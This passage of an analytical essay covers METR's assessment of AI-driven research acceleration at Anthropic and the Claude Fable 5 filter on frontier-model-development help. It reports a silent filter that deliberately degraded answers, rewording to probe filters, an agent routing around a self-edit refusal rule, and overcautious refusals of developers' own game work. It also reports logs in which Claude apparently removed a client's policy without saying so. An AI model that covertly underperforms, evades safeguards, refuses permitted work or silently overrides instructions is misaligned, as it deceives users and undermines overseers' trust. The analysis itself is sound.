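Anthropic drew a much more reassuring conclusion from its survey, writing in April that doubling its overall rate of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood estimates that doubling would take about a 5.3-fold uplift, and it understands that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project would say about 8-fold. By Redwood's formula, a real 40-fold speed-up would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic has not published the reasoning behind its figure. If it meant only that staff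 would be giving answers like "40 times" by the time progress doubled, the claim would be about survey answers rather than how research works.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then asked how much of the change was due to AI. It published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

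METR's staff had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that they did not ask to try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this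 person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The baseline period is longer than the twelve months in Cotra's summary, so it is somewhat closer to the one Anthropic's policy requires. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

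The published part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR plotted the score of each model, including those Anthropic never released, against time. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

METR gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates how wrong the estimate could be. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned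 to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace. A jump would be much less worrying than a faster trend, because it happens once. With the unreleased internal models added, a jump alone no longer fits, though a jump combined with a faster trend still might. A LessWrong user, in dprkay's *Shortform* (2026), redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models and got a good fit from a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The exercise is informal and involves guessing which unnamed model is which, but 1.63 is well within METR's range. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

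### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A new training method can speed up AI progress even if people write all the code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thought other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest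 factor.

Outsiders cannot check this judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of research bottlenecks, which are needed to work out how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information that could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

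The reason Anthropic gave is plausible, and the same concern would lead a developer to withhold an unpublished training method from a customer. Still, the public can inspect the benchmark estimate, which could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, but METR's greater confidence in a doubling comes from evidence that nobody else can assess. METR noted that criticising redactions could lose it future access to companies, which gave it reason to be careful and tactful. It criticised them anyway, which counts in its favour. The doubling deserves more confidence than the figure of 80 percent, because the only public support for that figure is a few interviews and METR's word.

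METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. So the assessment doesn't show whether safety research is keeping up with the faster pace.

### What Anthropic had told the public in August

Anthropic had given a more modest estimate three months earlier, in its August risk report. According to the financial news service Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic had become less confident of this because models had begun to saturate its most concrete tests.

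METR also read the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of an acceleration of 1.1, which would call for a very different level of concern than 1.97.

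In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. These positions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

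### What a doubling implies about researchers

If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, Anthropic's researchers must be much more than twice as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, translate METR's two figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. By Redwood's formula, an overall acceleration of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve about 2.05 times as fast, which requires researchers to be about 3.7 times as fast.

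Cotra gets a higher figure from similar reasoning. Doubling overall progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra's model gives researchers and computing power equal weight, so the researcher speed-up is the square of that, or between four and nine. Because ideas have become harder to find during the months of faster progress, Cotra thinks the speed-up may now be about ten. That would be close to the 12-fold gain in the October polls, but the agreement is weak support. METR regarded the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and people in METR's own trial had misjudged even the direction of AI's effect.

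All of these figures are far above Redwood's 1.55 from April. Part of the difference may be real growth over six months. The estimates Anthropic's staff gave tripled between March and October, and the amount of code merged per person had already tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If the true speed-up also tripled from Redwood's starting point, it would have reached about 4.7, which is between the speed-ups required for a 1.7-fold acceleration and for a doubling. This is only a rough consistency check. Redwood's April figure may also have been too low, or AI may account for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

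The forecasters were surprised. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive one gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose work Kwa cites for the conversion formula, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 some weeks before.

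The assessment also bears on the argument that a shortage of chips would cancel any gain from faster researchers. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) reasons that research labour at Anthropic grew faster while computing power did not, and progress still roughly doubled. That rules out the strictest version of the argument, but not a bottleneck that appears later, once researchers have used up the experiments their chips allow, which Davidson always thought more plausible. Some new algorithms may also emerge only in larger training runs, which faster researchers can't speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted.

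### Applying a company-wide figure to a single request

METR's figure doesn't directly apply to decisions about whether Claude should help a customer, because customers lack Anthropic's chips, expert staff and unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. That number is rough, but an outside team would probably get much less from the same model.

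A doubling at a new company with five thousand chips could matter too, but nobody has published a comparable assessment of such a company.

METR also doesn't give figures for separate stages of model development. Its estimate would be the same whether AI helped mostly through scaffolds that run experiments overnight, faster kernels, or faster debugging. Anyone designing a filter would want to know which of these matters most, since a filter has to treat some kinds of help differently from others.

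Redwood's formula gives a partial answer. If AI makes coding twice as fast, and coding is half the job, researchers become 1.33 times as fast and algorithms improve about 1.17 times as fast. If AI instead makes experiments run twice as fast on the same chips, C doubles, and algorithms improve about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). The faster code may also shorten the main training runs. But doubling experiment speed is much harder than doubling coding speed, at least where experts have already tuned the training code.

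A developer could measure this more directly on its own staff. METR's follow-up trial suggests that few people would agree to work without AI altogether. But a company could withhold one kind of help at a time, such as kernel optimisation, from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare how many useful experiments they and the other teams finish. METR recommends asking managers, rather than the people using AI, how much more valuable the work has become. Managers could answer separately for scaffolds, training code and infrastructure. The results would come from people using a frontier company's chips, so the developer would still have to estimate how much of the gain a customer could obtain.

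## Filtering requests by topic: the Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic began restricting this kind of help in June 2026, five months before METR published its assessment. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with an invisible filter that made the model worse at helping people build frontier models. Within two days, after widespread protests, Anthropic replaced the filter with a visible one and warned that the new filter might flag more harmless requests.

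### The silent version

Fable 5 also had visible filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Each filter used a classifier, a model that sorts requests into categories. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Anthropic treated requests about frontier model development differently. Its examples were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and the design of machine learning chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but with reduced abilities. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which mentions three methods for reducing them. Anthropic could modify the prompt, for example by adding an instruction the user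 doesn't see. It could use a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity, and so its behaviour, in a chosen direction. Or it could train a small set of extra weights and attach them to the model for certain requests.

If an engineer at a company with 4,000 chips had asked Fable 5 why the chips stood idle half the time, the weakened model might have suggested two ordinary fixes and missed the important one. Its answer would have looked like any other. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that the filter would change little except the model's effectiveness at developing frontier models.

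Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Those few organisations would run into it often. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the filter would affect at least 30 percent of it (0.03/0.1), and if they sent ten times the average, at least 3 percent.

The launch announcement described the three visible filters but not this hidden one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* notes that Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Readers found the passage within hours. By the end of the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the filter visible.

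### What happens to a flagged request now

Under the revised design, what happens depends on whether the customer reaches the model through Anthropic's apps, as most individuals do, or through the API, the programming interface developers use to connect their own software.

| | Original filter | Revised filter, apps | Revised filter, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Fable 5, weakened | An Opus model, at first Opus 4.8 | Nobody, unless the developer has set up a fallback |
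| What the user sees | An ordinary answer | An answer with a notice naming the model | A refusal with a reason |

In the apps, the conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, switching back can trigger the filter again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation and they can reword it.

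Developers need to take more care with the API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refused request comes back as a normal response with the category "frontier_llm", not as an error. A program that only checks for errors would treat the refusal as a successful but empty reply. Developers can avoid this by setting the API to retry on another model. For about an hour afterwards, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over.

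The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results. An agent working overnight could set off the filter by opening a file about distributed training, even if its instructions never mentioned the subject. The silent filter would have left the agent working with worse advice. Now that the filter is visible, the agent either stops or continues with a weaker model, and the developer can check the logs to find out which happened.

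### Why a visible filter catches more

Anthropic had hidden the filter partly to keep it narrow. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could be more precise and would let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the filter flags).

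People can probe the filter by trial and error. Someone who wants help with a pretraining pipeline sends a request and sees the notice. They then call the pipeline a "document processor", remove the number of chips, and try again until the notice stops appearing. To prevent this, the classifier has to catch the reworded requests too, and some of those look just like requests from people who really are processing documents. If the filter is silent, the person doesn't learn which wording got through.

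The silent filter would have been harder to detect on some requests than on others. Someone who asks for advice on choosing training data may not discover for months that the advice was poor, whereas someone who asks for a faster kernel can time it. They could send the same task in fifty wordings and see whether the results fell into a fast group and a slow group. That takes more effort than reading a notice, but a laboratory with thousands of chips could easily do it. The filter would probably have worked best against people without the staff or equipment to test the answers, rather than against the organisations Anthropic was most worried about.

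Anthropic now charges for requests it refuses in this category, even when the model has produced no output, to discourage large-scale probing. But the charge is small. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens, so 100,000 requests of 400 tokens each would cost $400. Rate limits and the risk of losing an account are probably better deterrents.

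Anthropic said users might see more false positives from the visible filter while the company refined its classifiers, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The revised system card's description of the filter includes no estimate like the earlier 0.03 percent, only a statement that most AI development should be unaffected.

I still think the change was right. An engineer who knows that an answer came from Opus 4.8 can check it, reword the request or use another company's model. If nobody can tell whether the filter affected an answer, everyone who works on machine learning has reason to doubt the answers they get, including the great majority whom the filter never affected.

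### The reasons for the filter and the objections to them

Anthropic's main reason for the filter was the risk of speeding up other developers who would build equally dangerous models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. The terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop a company that signs up under another name and doesn't mind losing the account, whereas the filter still applies to that company's requests.

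In its favour, the filter targets help that matters mainly to organisations with large clusters, so a well-built version would not affect students and small companies. A customer whose request is wrongly flagged can still get help from a good model. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had probably doubled, largely because of AI, makes the concern harder to dismiss than it was in June, when Willison thought the justification sounded like science fiction. But an outside customer would probably gain less than Anthropic has.

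The filter's boundary is unclear. Anthropic was targeting language models and the equipment for training them, so Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead its effort to build an AI scientist, was exaggerating when he joked that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" if asked about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. But a team that trains a protein model on five hundred chips needs much the same code for dividing the work as a team that trains a chatbot, and a classifier given only that code will have trouble telling them apart. Anthropic has given examples of what it filters but no definition, so the protein team can't work out in advance whether its requests will be filtered.

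The loudest complaint was about hidden errors. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned AI". When an experiment fails, a researcher needs to know whether the idea or the code was at fault. The silent filter would have added a third possibility, that the model had given worse help than it could, and the researcher could not have ruled it out.

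Anthropic's safety analysis strengthens this objection. The same system card assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. The silent filter would have made the model underperform at those developers, though more narrowly and by Anthropic's design. Users who had learned to expect this might have found it harder to notice or report a model that underperformed without Anthropic intending it. The visible fallback removes this problem. Lambert added a note crediting Anthropic for the quick change but saying that it did not fully restore trust.

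Critics also suspected Anthropic of self-interest. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the filter strengthened "the argument that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology, if the danger was real, and called the hidden version a market entrenchment tactic.

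Some of Anthropic's wording supports the suspicion. Its API documentation describes the filtered category as help with "the development of competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict, and doesn't mention safety there. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a further reason, which a spokesperson gave after the reversal. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips. That may be a good reason, but it is different from a concern about weak safeguards, because an American company can have weak safeguards too.

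Anthropic probably had both safety and business motives for the filter, since its design doesn't fit either one perfectly. If Anthropic only cared about safety, it would probably make room for developers with strong safeguards of their own. It has vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions none for frontier model development. A purely commercial filter would probably also cover help with coding agents, which compete directly with Anthropic's own products, but Anthropic's examples don't include them. Mixed motives don't make the risk less real, but they are a good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to check where it draws the line.

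The hardest objection to answer concerns the concentration of power. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic withheld its best model from other people's frontier research while using it for its own, which slows the followers while the leader keeps advancing. Howard proposed instead that the laboratory with the best model be barred from using it for frontier work, while everyone else may do so. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

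This doesn't quite follow. Suppose the leader stops and three rivals use its model to catch up. As soon as one of them trains something better, the frontier has advanced, the rule applies to that rival, and the other two can use its model. Progress might be slower, but it would continue, and more companies would be close to the frontier, each with its own standard of safety. Laboratories would also have little reason to release models they weren't allowed to use themselves.

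Howard's criticism of the filter still holds. The largest known case of AI accelerating frontier research is inside Anthropic, and a filter on customers doesn't affect it. The filter does very little for someone who worries mainly about the overall pace of AI, or about a model helping to build successors that people can't check. It makes more sense for someone who thinks Anthropic's safeguards are better than those of the companies trailing it.

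### A filter on a model below the threshold

Anthropic applied the filter to a model that it judged to be below its threshold for automated R&D. This judgement, in the same system card, covers Fable 5 because Mythos 5 has the same weights. Anthropic found that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

The two decisions are compatible because a model can fall far short of that threshold and still save a competitor several weeks on a training cluster. Anthropic did something similar in biology, adding new filters to Fable 5 even though it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. It admitted that the biology judgement was close, but for AI research it described the model as "well below" its human engineers.

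The filter must therefore depend on a lower standard than the threshold. Anthropic originally referred to the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development", which suggests what the standard might be, but it didn't say how much acceleration was enough. Without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell which future models will have the filter, whether a particular model should have had it sooner, or what evidence would persuade Anthropic to remove it.

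In September, Anthropic again judged its newest model, Mythos 5.1, to be well below the level of its researchers. By November, that judgement was in dispute. Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discussed the company's position on the next model under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated R&D. Crossing the threshold would not by itself require a stricter filter, because most of the policy's requirements at that point concern Anthropic's own research.

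### How much the fallback withholds

When a flagged request falls back to Opus 4.8, the customer loses only the difference between that model and Claude Fable 5. Apart from the nuisance, that loss is the filter's only effect on a dangerous user, and a harmless user flagged by mistake loses just as much.

Anthropic's test of speeding up a small model's training gives a rough idea of how much a customer loses by getting help from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Mythos 5 made the training code 69.61 times as fast, and Opus 4.8 made it 32.64 times as fast. At those rates, training that took 70 minutes would take about one minute with Fable 5's help and just over two minutes with Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 would save the customer about 98 percent as much time as Fable 5, but each run would take 2.1 times as long.

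The ratio probably overstates the gap, because Opus 4.8 tended to stop optimising early. A customer who kept telling it to continue might get close to Opus 4.7's average of 50.67, which would reduce the ratio to about 1.4. The gap may be wider on long, complex tasks such as building a training cluster's software, since Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with a task's length and complexity. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research, and labs, told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other frontier models, but benchmark points can't be converted into months of progress.

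Redwood's formula can convert these ratios into estimates of research speed, which matters more. If a laboratory could run 2.1 times as many experiments on the same chips, its work on algorithms would go about 1.4 times as fast (2.1^0.45). With a ratio of 1.4, it would go about 1.16 times as fast. Both estimates are far too high for a real laboratory, because the test starts from slow code, while experts will usually have tuned a real laboratory's code already.

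Suppose instead that Fable 5 could make a well-tuned training system 10 percent faster and Opus 4.8 could make it 5 percent faster. The fallback would then slow research on algorithms by about 2 percent and add about $2.9 million to the cost of a training run that would otherwise cost $60 million. The percentages are invented, but they show how a filter can cost a large developer millions of dollars while barely delaying its next model.

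The gap also closes over time, because Anthropic keeps releasing better models without this filter. Opus 5, released by September 1, has no fallback for questions about frontier model development. It scored slightly above Mythos 5.1 on CoBench, although Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 a little more useful in practice and the test doesn't specifically cover the filtered work. Still, by this measure, a customer denied Fable 5's help in June could buy something comparable within three months.

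Getting the help three months late would also delay training a model by much less than three months, since the customer had Opus 4.8 the whole time. If the line restricted help that would save a near-frontier developer months, most of the requests this filter caught probably would not have needed filtering. The filter could have mattered for a few requests, such as those that called for an unusual method that Fable 5 could find and Opus 4.8 could not. Nobody has published a measurement of how often that happens.

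### Later models and other companies

Anthropic has kept the filter but changed its scope. Its help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 now lists distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernels for certain "non-standard chips". The examples no longer include pretraining pipelines, though the list may not be complete.

| Model | Filter on frontier model development | Model that takes over |
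|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Yes | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | No | None needed |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes, for a small set of tasks | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The last row is uncertain because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and the help page and API documentation cover Fable 5.1 but not Fable 5.2. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the filter, because the Fable 5 announcement didn't mention it either. Anthropic kept a similar filter on the smaller Opus 5.5, so it would be odd to remove it from the more capable model.

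The mention of non-standard chips makes the filter easier to apply to kernels. A kernel's code doesn't show how many chips it will run on, but it does show which kind of chip it is for, and a student is much more likely to have a common Nvidia chip than a rare one. This criterion fits the national-security reason well, because a country that can't buy the leading chips has to write software for its own, but it is a poor fit for the worry about safeguards. A careless developer with ten thousand Nvidia chips could still get help with kernels, while a careful start-up with an unusual chip might not.

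Other companies restrict this kind of work mainly through their contracts. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a ban on using a model to create competing AI systems is standard in the industry. Understanding AI considered Fable 5's filters as a whole stricter than those on any other frontier model. The safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't specifically require a filter on customers' requests about frontier model development, though Google DeepMind's measures against large-scale misuse could include one. It is unclear whether either company runs such a filter anyway.

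OpenAI has declared that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High level for self-improvement. Under its framework, OpenAI responds by protecting against theft rather than limiting what customers may ask. Anthropic, by contrast, filtered requests to a model that it placed below its own threshold. The two thresholds measure different things, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's model is more dangerous to offer. But a customer whose request is blocked on Fable 5 may be able to take it to OpenAI, in which case the filter delays them only by the time it takes to open another account.

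## Counting the cost to legitimate developers

Even with a good classifier, a filter on help with AI development can easily catch a hundred harmless users for every dangerous one, because dangerous requests are so rare.

### Why most flags hit harmless requests

Suppose a model receives a million requests, ten of them dangerous, and its filter blocks 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 0.1 percent of the rest. The filter then blocks nine dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so less than 1 percent of the blocked requests are dangerous (9/1,009).

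| Change to the filter | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every dangerous request | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Makes a tenth as many wrong flags | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Checks only the 5,000 requests about large clusters, wrongly flagging 0.1% | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| Checks the same 5,000 requests, wrongly flagging 5% | 9 | 250 | 3.5% |

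Flagging fewer harmless requests improves the result much more than catching the last dangerous one. Narrowing the category looks better still, if all ten dangerous requests concern large clusters. But the 64 percent figure is too optimistic, because the harmless requests that remain are the ones most like the dangerous ones. For example, a university group that runs a shared cluster asks many of the same questions as a frontier laboratory. The last row uses a much higher error rate to account for this, and the narrow filter still flags only a quarter as many harmless requests as the original.

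A developer can also judge accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, one account sends all ten dangerous requests, and the developer acts only after three flags. The dangerous account will almost certainly reach three. Each harmless account has a 0.015 percent chance of doing so, so one or two of them will be caught as well, and about 40 percent of the accounts caught will be dangerous. This calculation assumes that errors are random, but in practice a team that splits a protein model across five hundred chips will trip the filter every day, for the same reason each time. A dangerous user can also spread requests over several accounts.

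A filter can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. The original filter flags about 111 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. That ratio could be acceptable in biology, where answering one dangerous request might help somebody start an epidemic. A single request about AI development matters much less, and the fallback still gives the dangerous user most of the help. Harmless users also lose little because they get the same fallback, but they have to put up with the interruption.

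Anthropic forecast that its original filter on frontier model development would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. If ten in a million were dangerous, at least 290 of the 300 would have been harmless. Anthropic would not count most of those as errors, because the filter targeted a topic. By that standard, it was correct to flag a careful company's question about its pretraining pipeline, even though the company lost the help. A filter can therefore have a very low official error rate and still deny legitimate developers a lot of help.

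### What broad filters have blocked

When Anthropic released Fable 5, almost all biology questions went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that the company had cut these fallbacks by about 85 percent. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help many more people interpret lab results or study for a biology course.

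If the mix of questions stayed the same, Anthropic would have let through about 85 of every 100 biology questions that fell back at launch had they been asked two months later. If nearly every biology question fell back at launch, roughly 15 percent still did after the update, many of them because Anthropic deliberately kept sending virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5. Anthropic also conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

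The 60 percent improvement in cybersecurity is harder to interpret, because Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls it a cut in false positives in one place and a cut in interventions per session in another. The company had also begun to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which it had deliberately blocked before, so part of the improvement comes from a change of policy rather than a more accurate classifier.

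Both figures are relative, and neither announcement gives the rate at which the filter flags harmless requests. There is even less evidence on frontier model development. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that its limits "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work", which could be true even if they affected a minority of that work every day. One user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper, but said that the work was still of high quality and that only the notice revealed the switch.

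Developers have also complained about written rules, which, unlike classifiers, the model itself has to interpret. In October 2026, a rule in Anthropic's coding tools against recreating existing games became public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that game developers then found Claude refusing to work on their own projects, and that it blocked some harmless reverse engineering. These are users' accounts, and nobody has counted the refusals. The rule probably had a good purpose, since scammers had threatened to turn developers' unfinished demos into complete games and release them first. But a model that sees only a folder of game code may not be able to tell who designed the game.

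A still broader rule affected a hobby project that resembles the self-editing agents in research papers. In *Claude Refused to Let My Self-Evolving AI Edit Its Own Files*, Stefan Dragos Nitu describes an agent that had been rewriting its own tools for thousands of rounds. When the agent read certain files, an old version of Anthropic's agent toolkit inserted a reminder to "refuse to improve or augment" the code. The agent judged its own file harmless but still refused to edit it. It could no longer edit more than fifteen files, including the whole notification system it had just built.

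The agent got around the rule by writing a new file beside each locked one. When a locked file produced messages reading "Infinityd since last check-in", the agent could not make the one-line fix, so it built another program to clean up the output. The agent was still just as able to change its own behaviour, but the rule made its code longer and harder to follow. Claude wrote the post, so its explanation of what triggered the reminder deserves some caution. The remedy was simple because the newer toolkit no longer contained the reminder's wording.

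### Interrupted work

An error rate per request understates how often wrong flags affect people who use agents. If the accounting company's agent takes 25 steps on each of 40 bugs, it makes 1,000 requests in a night. If each request independently had a 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one wrong flag that night would be 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But real errors cluster by subject, so the accounting agent would probably never trip a filter on AI development, while the protein team's agent might trip it most nights.

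The harm a flag does to a developer depends on whether another model takes over the task. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on several benchmarks with its safeguards switched on. On most of them, an Opus model finished the task when the safeguards intervened. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the task scored zero. A developer who has set up a fallback loses the difference in performance between the two models, while one who hasn't can lose a whole night's work. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), users reported sessions that stopped mid-task while Anthropic was tuning its biology filter.

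The hidden filter used in June could also cost people money without their knowing it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions researchers who worried that they had paid for answers Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

Some of the work near the filtered category is valuable. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 write faster kernels for seven open-source models that biologists use to study DNA and proteins. The models ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast with identical outputs, which cut the estimated chip costs of large analyses by 30 to 60 percent. Anthropic says such work normally takes a team of specialists weeks and that academic laboratories often can't afford it.

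Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, said the company limited some AI research skills, such as kernel work, when it trained Fable 5.2, which was released in November. He said it held these skills to about the level of Opus 5.5. Limiting the model this way doesn't involve flagging users, so there are no false positives, but the limit applies to a biologist as much as to a frontier laboratory. How much the biologist loses depends on how much better than Opus 5.5 the model would otherwise have been at these skills.

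### Lost trust and the sabotage dispute

Arbus was replying to an accusation by Pietro Schirano, a developer who had once worked for Anthropic on contract. On November 24, Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post had nearly three million views. Three days after the post, a developer known as Astropulse compared two image models. The one built with Claude's help looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one built with Google's Gemini Neon did after 4,000.

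The most detailed accusation came from outside AI research, from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper. Its software matches people partly by their stated preferences about looks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* that Keeper had Gemini audit its code and found rules that treated skin tone as a protected field. In a test Kozloski published, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the software discarded both. Keeper estimated that the software had silently dropped preferences for about 6.5 percent of the members who had written any about looks. Kozloski also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates members' IQ, but Keeper was still assembling evidence for that.

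*One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes logs in which Claude seems to agree to Keeper's policy, then removes it without reporting the removal. If the logs are accurate, Claude overrode its instructions and hid the fact, at least by omission. The logs don't show that Anthropic wanted this.

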